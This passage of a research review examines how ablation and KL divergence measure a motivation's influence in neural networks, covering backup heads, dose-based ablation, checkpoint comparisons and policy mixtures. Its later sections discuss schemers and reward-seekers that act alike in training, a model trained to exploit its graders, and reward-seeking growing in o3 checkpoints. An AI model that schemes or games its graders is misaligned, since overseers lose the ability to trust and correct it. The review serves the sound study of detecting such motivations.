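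The evidence beyond these sentences is weaker. In 11 of 12 tests across four groups of heads, components that grew more tended to do more of the repair, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. In eight other models, adding the method's chosen heads to an incomplete circuit helped more than adding random heads, and in five of those models it also helped more than adding the next most likely heads of the same type.

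It is also uncertain which of the eight are really backups. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that three of the four heads most like name movers had about the same effect on the logit difference with or without the name movers. Removing the name movers increased another backup's effect from 0.05 to 0.31, and changed one from lowering the difference by 0.36 to raising it by 0.24. Gong and colleagues measured changes in all the logits instead of the difference between two names' logits, which may explain part of the disagreement.

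### Ablation as a dose

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (October 2026) that backups are better understood as responses that were there before the removal than as components that start working because of it. They studied Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B as the models judged whether factual statements were true. Each statement had a partner with the opposite answer and otherwise identical wording. In each model, one or two neurons, which they call the core, accounted for 53–57% of the total effect on the verdict.

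They place every ablation of a core neuron on a scale λ. If the neuron's activation is a on the current statement and a′ on its partner, then replacing it with v gives the dose

$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2v - a - a'}{a - a'}$$

The normal activation has a dose of +1, the partner's activation has a dose of −1, and the midpoint, which favours neither answer, has a dose of 0. Suppose a neuron outputs 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner. Zero ablation gives a dose of (0 − 8)/4 = −2, so it inserts the opposite signal at twice the usual strength instead of just removing the original. Mean ablation is also unreliable. If the neuron's average output over all statements is 4, mean ablation gives a dose of 0 for that pair, but −1.5 for a pair with activations of 4.5 and 4.1. These negative doses are a form of spoofing, and their variation from prompt to prompt could account for some of the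 noise that Rushing and Nanda found.

Ahmad and colleagues then measured how much a later neuron, or another single direction in the weights, contributed to the verdict at each dose. To do this they replaced its activation with the value it takes on the partner statement when the core has the mirror-image dose. They found that the contribution approximately follows a straight line:

$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

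The constant "own" is what the direction contributes when the core is neutral, and γ is its response to the core's signal. Ahmad and colleagues call a direction with negative γ a counterweight and one with positive γ a relay. For example, a counterweight with own = 0.2 and γ = −1 contributes −0.8 in the intact model and 0.2 at a dose of 0. Its rule for responding is the same in both cases, although the increase of 1.0 looks like compensation. At a dose of −1 it contributes 1.2, because it now counteracts a false signal.

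Of the 81 later directions they tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. Of these, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. The lines, fitted at doses of +1, 0 and −1, also predicted the contributions at +½ and −½. The typical error was 9% of a direction's range, and the lines explained 65–91% of the variance, depending on the model. Seven of the ten heads they could test on GPT-2 small's Mary-and-John task also followed the law, and all seven were counterweights. Normalisation accounted for at most 4.5% of the responses they checked, much less than the roughly 30% Rushing and Nanda found, though the two experiments used different interventions.

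These results are good evidence against a simple switch, where the response would have stayed flat until the signal fell below some threshold and then risen. They do not show that the response is exactly linear, and Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that another smooth curve could fit. The law applies only between −1 and +1, the range of natural activations, because the responses level off beyond full reversal. The evidence from the four models comes from a single true/false task, and Ahmad and colleagues chose directions whose weights promote or suppress words related to truth, so the ratio of counterweights to relays might be quite different for other tasks or directions.

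"Standing opposition" is also a slightly misleading name for everything with a negative slope. Gong and colleagues found that the documented backups already contributed 0.57 to the correct name's margin in the intact model, and that this contribution rose to 1.68 after the name movers were removed. The name movers seem to reduce the backups' contribution without making them oppose the answer. Both backups and opposing components have the capacity to compensate before the ablation, but only the opposing components reduce the pattern's effect in the intact model.

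### Repair in larger models

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, published in November, measured the different kinds of repair separately. They ablated the heads that retrieve the right name in Mary-and-John sentences and used the identity

$$\text{harm} = \text{deficit} - \text{release} - \text{backup} - \text{normalisation}$$

The deficit is the direct contribution that the ablated heads lost, and the harm is the fall in the logit difference. Release is the reduction in suppression by copy-suppressing heads. Backup is the net change in the direct contributions of all other components.

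In GPT-2 XL, ablating ten retrieval heads caused 0.97 logits of repair. More of this came from backup, the extra help from other components (0.51), than from release, the lifting of suppression (0.32). This doesn't contradict the dose law, since a helpful component can also have a negative slope, but Gupta and colleagues didn't vary the dose to check whether these components do.

They then compared six Pythia models trained on the same data in the same order. For a deficit of 0.5 logits, the 410-million-parameter model repaired about 0.55, slightly more than it had lost, while the 12-billion-parameter model repaired about 0.12. The smaller model had more suppression to release, about 1.1 logits compared with 0.2. Its attention heads also restored about 80% of what remained after the release, compared with 9% in the larger model.

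The larger model's backups reduce the harm from ablation even though their net response is small. Gupta and colleagues found that holding the responding heads at their normal outputs while ablating the retrieval heads increased the harm by 0.30 logits in the 12-billion-parameter model, although the net attention response was only 0.07. A single head accounted for 90% of the positive response at 1 billion parameters, compared with 34 heads at 12 billion. They suggest that the responses of many heads may partly cancel one another in the larger model.

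If the trend held for other behaviours, single removals would understate influence less in larger models. But the scaling result comes from one templated task, and 12 billion parameters is small by current standards. Repair also didn't decline smoothly with model size. In a separate test, the 1-billion-parameter model overcorrected more than the smallest one.

### What the remedies answer and what they cost

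Each remedy measures something different from what a single removal measures. The run counts below are for one input and n components, and exclude a few runs that all the measurements share.

| Method | Question | Model runs |
|---|---|---|
| Single removal | Does the model need this component while the others work normally? | n |
| Joint removal | Does the model need anything in this group? | 1 per group, or 2ⁿ for all groups |
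| Conditional removal | What does each component do once a chosen group has gone? | 2n |
| Shapley or Banzhaf average | What does removing this component change on average, over many states of the rest? | 2ⁿ for an exact answer |
| Graded doses | How do later components respond to this signal? | n per dose |
| Holding later components fixed | What would removing this component do if the others didn't respond? | n |

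Removing each of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads individually takes 144 ablated runs. Removing every pair takes 10,296, and removing every possible group would take about 2 × 10⁴³. Even the 26 heads in the known circuit form 67 million groups, so Wang and colleagues used a greedy search to find groups whose removal affected the circuit and the full model differently. The largest discrepancy they found was 3.09 logits, 87% of the model's normal logit difference, and it came from removing groups that mixed several types of heads. They had missed these groups when they tested random groups and groups of heads with the same role.

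Conditional removal takes much less computation, but the researcher has to choose well what to remove first. The choice is easy when the researcher has already found the active component and suspects a backup. The method doesn't help much with two active duplicates that both look irrelevant, because there is no obvious place to start. For such cases, Mueller recommends also activating components in contexts where they are normally inactive, to see whether they can produce the behaviour.

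A conditional influence also differs from the increase in joint influence. In the additive version of the robot, removing the second pattern after the first has an influence of 2.65 nats relative to the robot with one pattern left. The same removal raises the joint influence, measured relative to the intact robot, from 0.24 to 8.2 nats, an increase of about 7.95. A researcher has to say which one they are reporting.

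With Shapley and Banzhaf averages, a researcher doesn't have to choose a starting set. Gong and colleagues describe Neuron Shapley, a method from 2020, as averaging a component's effects across many groups. A researcher can estimate a Shapley value by drawing random orders and removing the components one at a time, which takes n runs per order. The Banzhaf average gives equal weight to every group of other components. With two duplicates, both methods assign 1.32 nats to each. If the robot had ten duplicates and any one of them were enough, each would have a Shapley value of 0.26 nats and a Banzhaf value of 0.005. The Shapley values would still add up to 2.65 nats, but the Banzhaf values would add up to only 0.05.

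Both averages depend on how finely the researcher divides the network. If the praise pattern consists of two parts that are useless without each other, and the researcher counts them separately, the tidiness pattern's Shapley value rises from 1.32 to 1.77 nats, although the robot has not changed. In a large network, most of the groups in the average also involve removing many components at once. The Banzhaf average mainly describes a component's effect when about half the others are missing, which may have little to do with how the model normally behaves.

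Holding later components fixed is the closest counterpart to the Halpern–Pearl test for preemption, and it shows what an active pattern was doing before its backup responded. But it can also attribute influence to a pattern that never affects the output. In one of McGrath and colleagues' toy models, a later component always subtracts exactly what an earlier one adds. Removing the earlier component while holding the later one fixed leaves the subtraction in place, so the output changes. Holding components fixed can also disrupt the components that follow them. In the three largest Pythia models, holding both the backup and the copy-suppressing heads at their normal outputs made the harm larger than the original deficit.

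Graded doses are most useful for explaining how compensation works. They can show that a response is steady and predictable, but they require pairs of inputs that differ in one known respect. Counterfactual ablation requires the same kind of pairs, which are hard to make for a motivation.

### No influence or no unique influence

Rushing and Nanda ask whether a component with a large direct effect is irrelevant or important when other components fully compensate for its removal. McGrath and colleagues ask whether the responsible component is the one that acts in the intact network or the one that would take over if it were removed. Mallen's formula doesn't settle either question, because an irrelevant pattern and a fully backed-up one both have an influence of 0.

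That 0 is the right number for some decisions. If developers plan to stop the robot grabbing trash by removing its praise pattern, the 0 correctly tells them that the plan will fail. But it doesn't show that the robot doesn't care about praise. The pattern has no unique influence in this context, meaning that removing it alone changes nothing because the other pattern can do the same job, but the pair has an influence of 2.65 nats. Reporting both numbers is more informative than splitting the 2.65 equally between the two patterns. A dormant backup would get the same two numbers, so the researcher should also check whether the pattern is active in the intact model.

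It may be unclear whether two circuits are two patterns or one. If they do the same thing in every context, it is reasonable to call them one trash-grabbing pattern with two parts. An influence of 0 from removing one circuit then means the removal was incomplete. But tidiness and praise are different motivations, and combining them would hide a difference that matters. When nobody is watching, the praise pattern is inactive, and removing the tidiness pattern alone has an influence of 2.65 nats.

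Changing the context can therefore reveal a motivation's influence without searching through combinations of removals, provided someone can find a context where the motivations favor different actions. Training contexts may be a poor place to look, because Mallen's reward-seeker and schemer choose the same actions there. If an AI had both motivations, either one would be enough to produce almost everything it did in training, so removing just one might change very little.

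## Using the measure to say that training made a pattern stronger

The argument in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* is mostly about how a pattern's influence changes during training. A pattern has gained influence, and so counts as selected, if removing it changes the action distribution more than removing it did earlier in training. If the trash-grabbing pattern's influence rises from 0.2 to 1.05 nats, Mallen's explanation is that reinforcement learning has strengthened the pattern's circuit. This explanation concerns only the circuit, but the KL divergence also depends on the rest of the network.

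### Comparing checkpoints

A checkpoint is a copy of the network's weights saved at one moment in training. To track a pattern, a researcher takes several checkpoints, removes the pattern from each, and computes the KL divergence between the ablated and intact versions of the same checkpoint. The divergence between two different checkpoints would instead measure how much training has changed the model's behaviour overall.

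The contexts have to be the same for the two checkpoints being compared. Suppose the robot meets trash in one context out of a hundred early in training, and in one out of ten after it has learned to look for trash. Its trash-grabbing pattern could have an influence of 1.05 nats in front of trash at both checkpoints, but the average over the robot's own experience would rise from about 0.01 to 0.1 nats. The pattern would then affect more of what the robot does, but only because the robot meets trash more often.

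Keeping the pattern the same is harder. Reusing the old removal operation can fail because training may have moved the pattern. If the signal now lies along a direction 60 degrees from the old one, projecting out the old direction removes only a quarter of it (in general, cos² of the angle). Suppose the pattern adds 2 to the logit for grabbing, and the robot would grab with probability 0.30 without it. Removing the pattern's whole contribution gives an influence of 0.47 nats, while removing a quarter of it gives 0.03. The researcher would wrongly report that the rotated pattern had nearly vanished.

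The measure can also rise when the pattern hasn't become stronger. A direction that once represented "trash in view" may later represent "supervisor in view", and projecting it out could then have a larger effect for a reason unrelated to trash. To rule this out, the researcher would have to repeat the specificity checks at every checkpoint.

The other option is to search for the pattern again at each checkpoint. This works even if the pattern rotates, but a search may find strong patterns more completely than weak ones, which would exaggerate growth. It seems best to do both, applying the operation found at each checkpoint to all the others. If the old and new operations both show a rise, the conclusion doesn't depend on the choice between them.

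### A larger divergence from the same vote

Even if the pattern is removed perfectly at every checkpoint, a change in its influence doesn't necessarily mean that training changed its strength. For a pattern that adds b to the logit of one action, the influence is ln(1 − q + qe^b) − bq, where q is the action's probability without the pattern. Training can change q by changing other patterns, even if b stays the same. For example, if the pattern favours grabbing, q could rise when a cautious pattern that initially discouraged the robot from touching anything weakens, and rise again when other patterns later come to favour grabbing too.

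| Stage of training | Vote for grabbing | Probability without the pattern | Probability with it | Influence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong caution | 2 | 0.02 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| Weak caution | 2 | 0.30 | 0.76 | 0.47 |
| Others favour grabbing | 2 | 0.90 | 0.985 | 0.11 |
| Others favour it more, vote has grown | 3 | 0.95 | 0.997 | 0.10 |

The vote is the same in every row except the last, but the influence rises almost sixfold from the first row to the second and then falls. In the last row, the vote is 50% larger than in the second row, but the influence is only about a fifth as large.

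Losing a backup pattern can change the measured influence even more. If further training destroyed the praise pattern in the robot with two sufficient reasons to grab trash, the influence of its tidiness pattern would rise from 0 to 2.65 nats, even though the tidiness pattern itself had not changed.

Influence can also rise because the policy (the rule that gives the robot's action probabilities) becomes more deterministic. Suppose training doubles all the logits. For the original trash-grabbing pattern, this changes the default distribution from (0.90, 0.08, 0.02) to about (0.992, 0.008, 0.0005), and the intervened distribution from (0.30, 0.50, 0.20) to about (0.24, 0.66, 0.11). The influence triples from 1.05 to 3.14 nats. The pattern's vote, which is measured in logits, has doubled, but so has every other pattern's vote, and the pattern's own computation hasn't changed.

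The KL divergence measures influence correctly in all of these cases. If a rival has gone, the remaining pattern is responsible for more of what the robot does, and Mallen's definition counts that as selection. But a rise in influence alone doesn't show that training reinforced the pattern's circuit. To support that inference, a researcher should report the vote as well as the influence.

Swapping parts between checkpoints would separate the two causes more directly. Suppose the vote grows from 2 to 3 while q rises from 0.02 to 0.30, so that the influence rises from 0.08 to 1.01 nats. Putting the later pattern into the early network would give an influence of 0.26 nats, and putting the early pattern into the later network would give 0.47. The larger vote therefore adds 0.18 nats if the vote changes before q and 0.54 if it changes after. Averaging over the two orders, as the Shapley value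 does, attributes 0.36 nats of the rise to the pattern and 0.57 to the rest of the network.

*CO-GRAFT* (Selvendran, 2026) applied the same idea to language models that answer questions with a search engine. The trained model and its untrained predecessor write each answer together, dividing four roles between them: reasoning, deciding whether to search, writing the query, and extracting the final answer. The method tries all 16 assignments and uses Shapley values to divide the improvement among the roles. Writing queries never accounted for more than 15% of the improvement. These roles are stages of the model's output, so the method doesn't isolate an internal pattern, and it measures accuracy instead of action probabilities. Grafting an internal pattern would be harder, since the later layers of one checkpoint may not process signals from another correctly.

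### A guidance branch that training switches off

The closest thing to a published influence trajectory comes from *Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Counterfactual Semantic-Social World Models* (Martinez, Li and colleagues, October 2026), which had a different aim. The study trained groups of simulated agents that could not communicate. In Tag, three agents chase a faster one. In Spread, three agents try to cover three landmarks without colliding. In Adversary, two agents head for a target landmark while an opponent tries to work out which one it is.

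Each agent has a base policy and a guidance branch. The branch contains a frozen model that predicts what each available action would lead to over the next five steps. A trainable network turns each prediction into a score, and a trainable gate scales all the scores. The agent then adds them to the base logits:

$$\text{logit}_k = \text{base}_k + \alpha_n \times \text{gate} \times \text{score}_k$$

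This is literally a vote. The coefficient α falls linearly to zero over about the first 244 training updates, a procedure called annealing, so the agents get help early in training and have to act without it later.

At every update, the researchers computed the KL divergence between the policies with and without the branch, averaged over the situations the agents had met. They put the policy with the branch first, the reverse of Mallen's order. The last column of the table gives the final improvement over the best competing method, in points on a normalised scale.

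| Task | Update with the highest KL | Highest KL (nats) | Final improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tag | 126 | 0.069 | 10.67 |
| Spread | 111 | 0.233 | 6.46 |
| Adversary | 130 | 0.141 | 0.33 |

In all three tasks the divergence rose, peaked and then fell almost to zero, even though α was falling from the start. By the peaks, α had fallen to about half its initial value. The KL divergence grows roughly with the square of a small vote, so the fall in α alone would have cut the divergence to about a quarter. Martinez and colleagues attribute the rise to the gate and the scoring network, which were learning to use the predictions while the base policy and the situations also changed. After the peak, the fall in α outweighed this learning.

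The measurement avoids most of the difficulties with ablation because the branch is a separate module. It doesn't have to be searched for, and adding zero to the logits is the correct way to turn it off. A pattern that training has spread through a network would have to be found first, and it couldn't be turned off this way. The curve still combines changes in the votes, the base policy and the situations encountered, so it doesn't show how much each contributed.

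The agents improved most in Tag, where the branch had the least influence. Such a mismatch can arise because the divergence measures only the branch's immediate effect on actions, while the branch also affects which experiences the agents learn from. In Adversary, agents trained without the branch stayed near an early plateau, while agents that had the branch and then lost it kept improving, so their final policy depended on a branch that no longer had any influence. A pattern could likewise shape an AI's motivations and then disappear, and ablating parts of the finished model would not detect it.

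### Flipping an input instead

*Breaking Habits* (Suau, June 2025) uses the KL divergence to track how much an agent relies on a piece of information. Suau used a corridor with a key at one end and a door at the other. The agent observes its position and whether it has the key. It earns a reward for reaching the door with the key, and in training it always starts near the key. An agent that fetches the key first can ignore whether it has the key, because it must already have it by the time it is near the door. This habit works in training but fails if the agent starts beside the door without the key.

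Suau compared two ways of training. One weights each update by the action's Q-value, which is the total reward expected after taking it. The other uses the advantage, which is the Q-value minus the average value of the agent's situation as the agent represents it. For an agent that represents only its position and stands next to the door, moving right has a Q-value of 1 with the key and 0 without it. If the agent acts at random, the advantages are 0.305 and −0.695. Once it chooses well 90% of the time, they are 0.006 and −0.994. Training with the advantage then barely rewards the common case of moving right with the key but strongly penalises the rare mistake of moving right without it, which pushes the agent to notice the key.

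Suau computed the KL divergence between the agents' action probabilities with and without the key, at each position, after 10,000, 50,000 and 100,000 training steps. Agents trained on advantages relied on the key, while those trained on Q-values could learn to ignore it. In a second environment, a maze where a coloured signal shows which way to go, Suau flipped the signal and averaged the divergence over 100 episodes. After 100,000 steps, the advantage agent used the signal throughout the maze, but the Q-value agent largely ignored it except at the starting point. These environments were built to expose such habits, and Suau draws no conclusion about more complex environments.

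Unlike removing a component, flipping an input shows whether the agent uses a piece of information by any route, so a backup inside the network can't hide the dependence, and the researcher doesn't have to know where the information is processed. But flipping replaces true information with false information instead of removing it, and it doesn't show which computation responded. For example, deleting the trash from the robot's camera image would change the behaviour of both a robot that likes tidiness and one that likes praise. A motivation that is always on also has no input bit to flip. For those cases a researcher would need ablation, or a way to change what the AI believes.

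### Weight and influence in a mixture of policies

Several recent models of selection describe a pattern's success by a weight or a frequency, with no ablation. In July 2026, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, proposed what they call a clean special case of Mallen's model. A language model behaves as though it first picks one of several fixed policies and then responds as that policy would:

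$$\pi_w(y\mid x) = \sum_i w_i\,\pi_i(y\mid x)$$

Here x is the prompt, y is the response, and the weights w_i come from applying the softmax function to trainable scores η_i. If policy i earns an average reward of r_i and the whole mixture earns R, then gradient ascent on the reward changes the scores at the rate

$$\frac{d\eta_i}{dt} = w_i\,(r_i - R)$$

The gradient formula resembles the replicator equation of evolutionary game theory, dw_i/dt = w_i(r_i − R), under which a type's share of the population grows in proportion to how far its fitness exceeds the average. However, the gradient formula describes changes in the scores behind the weights rather than in the weights themselves. Natural gradient ascent, a variant of gradient ascent, gives the replicator equation exactly.

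The difference matters for rare policies. With two policies, the weight w of the better one grows at a rate proportional to w(1 − w) under the replicator equation, and to w²(1 − w)² under ordinary gradient ascent. Under the replicator equation, the better policy therefore grows at 4% of the speed when it has 1% of the weight that it would have at 50%. Under gradient ascent, the figure is 0.16%.

Barzdukas and colleagues prove that every policy with less than the highest reward eventually loses all its weight. If two policies tie for the highest reward, the one that started with more weight pulls further ahead, whereas under the replicator equation their ratio would stay constant. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* also covers these rich-get-richer dynamics. So if a schemer and a reward-seeker earned equal rewards, the outcome could depend on which was more common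 before reinforcement learning. This fits Mallen's emphasis on implicit priors.

In the main experiment, a small language model learned to answer multiple-choice questions as either Alice or Bob. Alice answers questions labelled A and refuses those labelled B, and Bob does the reverse. The questions differ only in their labels. Before reinforcement learning, the model chose each name about half the time. After training only on questions labelled A, it almost always chose Alice. Its accuracy on those questions rose from 40% to 63%, while its accuracy on questions labelled B fell from 40% to zero. Every response begins with a name, so the researchers could read each policy's weight from the output at every stage.

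A policy's weight is still not its influence. To ablate the first of two policies, one can delete it and let the second produce every response. The intervened distribution is then π₂, the default distribution is wπ₁ + (1 − w)π₂, and the influence is

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_2\,\|\,w\pi_1 + (1-w)\pi_2\big) \le -\ln(1-w)$$

The bound holds because the default probability of any response is at least (1 − w) times its probability under π₂. The influence reaches the bound when the policies have no responses in common, and it is zero when they behave identically. The middle column below is for policies that take a particular action with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1.

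| Weight of the removed policy | Policies identical | Policies differ, 0.9 against 0.1 | Nothing in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.37 | 0.69 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 1.24 | 2.30 |

Alice and Bob never give the same response, so Alice's influence is −ln(1 − w), which grows without limit as her weight approaches 1. If both answered every question correctly and differed only in the name, Alice at a weight of 0.5 would still have an influence of 0.69 nats on the full response, but none on the chosen answer. A schemer and a reward-seeker that act alike in training would belong in the first column, where the influence is zero even at a weight of 0.9.

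*Physics of RL*, a March 2026 post, adds learning within each policy. It divides an AI's attempts at a task into those that involve reasoning about reward and those that don't, and gives each kind its own skill, meaning its average reward. Both skills improve with practice, and improvements can transfer between training environments. If reward-seeking gives an advantage and transfers at least as well as task-specific skills, it becomes dominant once the environments are diverse enough. The rarer reward-seeking is at first, the more environments this takes.

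In this model, reward-seeking can also be frequent without having much influence. Both skills can eventually earn the maximum reward, and if that takes the same action, an AI might reason about reward almost every time yet act the same way without that reasoning. But if reward-seeking takes over early, the other skill gets little practice, and removing reward-seeking would greatly disrupt the AI's behavior. The post warns against taking the details too seriously, since the model assumes, for example, that practice at one kind of attempt never helps the other.

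Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (3 December 2026) introduces a formal way to measure the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and tests it on real training runs. How often a trait appears is easier to measure than its influence and may be enough to predict what training will favour, but a developer can't learn from frequency alone whether removing the trait would change the AI's actions.

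### Motivations that look alike in training

In a May 2026 follow-up, Mallen explains why a developer might care about more than how often a behaviour occurs. Seeing an AI exploit a faulty test, for example, doesn't reveal its motivation. A capable reward-seeker might look for new and creative ways to get reward when they became available, while a kludge fitted to the training tasks would be unlikely to do so. Mallen also expects motivations to keep changing during deployment, particularly if AIs gain better memory and learn continually, so a measurement from the last training checkpoint could go out of date.

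Behavioural tests can separate some of these motivations by creating situations where they favour different actions. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) did this for several checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run that was aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. They made two copies of each checkpoint and trained them on invented documents such as news articles and textbooks. For one copy, the documents implied that the grader rewards a certain coding style while another authority, such as the user or OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite. For the other copy, the preferences were reversed. The grader gap is the difference in how often the two copies use the style. If they use it 70% and 30% of the time, the gap is 40 percentage points.

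The gap tended to grow during reinforcement learning. When the documents set two other authorities against each other, the gaps stayed small and fairly flat, so the model had not simply become more responsive to authority. On a test where finishing a task requires breaking a promise, the late checkpoint's honesty depended on what it believed the grader rewarded much more than the early checkpoint's did. As a check on the method, Højmark and colleagues also tested a model that other researchers had trained to exploit its graders. That training raised its average gap on one coding style from 33 to 86 points.

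The growth may not occur in every model. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (December 2026), vigji tried to reproduce the effect with Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find it. The models and training runs differ, so this result doesn't contradict the findings for o3, but it weakens any claim that reinforcement learning always makes models seek reward.

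The contrastive test changes a belief and leaves the motivation in place, so nobody has to find the motivation inside the network, and internal backups are not a problem. The test cannot distinguish an AI that values the grader's approval for its own sake from one that wants approval to protect some other goal. Højmark and colleagues count both as reward-seeking.

Ablation might help show whether an AI values approval directly or seeks it only to serve a long-term goal. Suppose a researcher found a pattern that represents such a goal and could remove it without harming the AI's abilities. The removal should shrink the grader gap if the AI sought approval only to serve that goal, but the gap should remain if the AI valued approval directly. The contrastive test would also help check the removal itself. Ablating a true reward-seeking pattern should eliminate the grader gap while leaving the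 AI able to write code in either style and to say what the grader prefers.

Comparing such ablations across checkpoints could test a more specific prediction. Mallen describes how a schemer might turn into a reward-seeker during training, because the parts of it that would do anything other than pursue reward are never used and gradually disappear. Its behaviour in training would not change, but removing its long-term goal should take away its reason to pursue reward early in training and have no effect later. However, a direct desire for reward could also develop alongside the original goal and act as a backup. Removing the goal would then stop having an effect even though the goal was still there. A researcher would have to remove the desire for reward as well before concluding that the scheming had gone.

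As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published this kind of measurement for a motivation that arose in training. The guidance branch is an engineered module, Suau's experiments change an input, and Højmark and colleagues change a belief. A mixture like Alice and Bob would be a good place to start, because the names in the responses give the true value of w. A researcher could look for the internal signal that selects Alice, remove it at each checkpoint, and compare the resulting KL divergence with −ln(1 − w). If the two values disagreed for a motivation planted on purpose, researchers would have little reason to trust the ablation for a motivation that developers only suspect.
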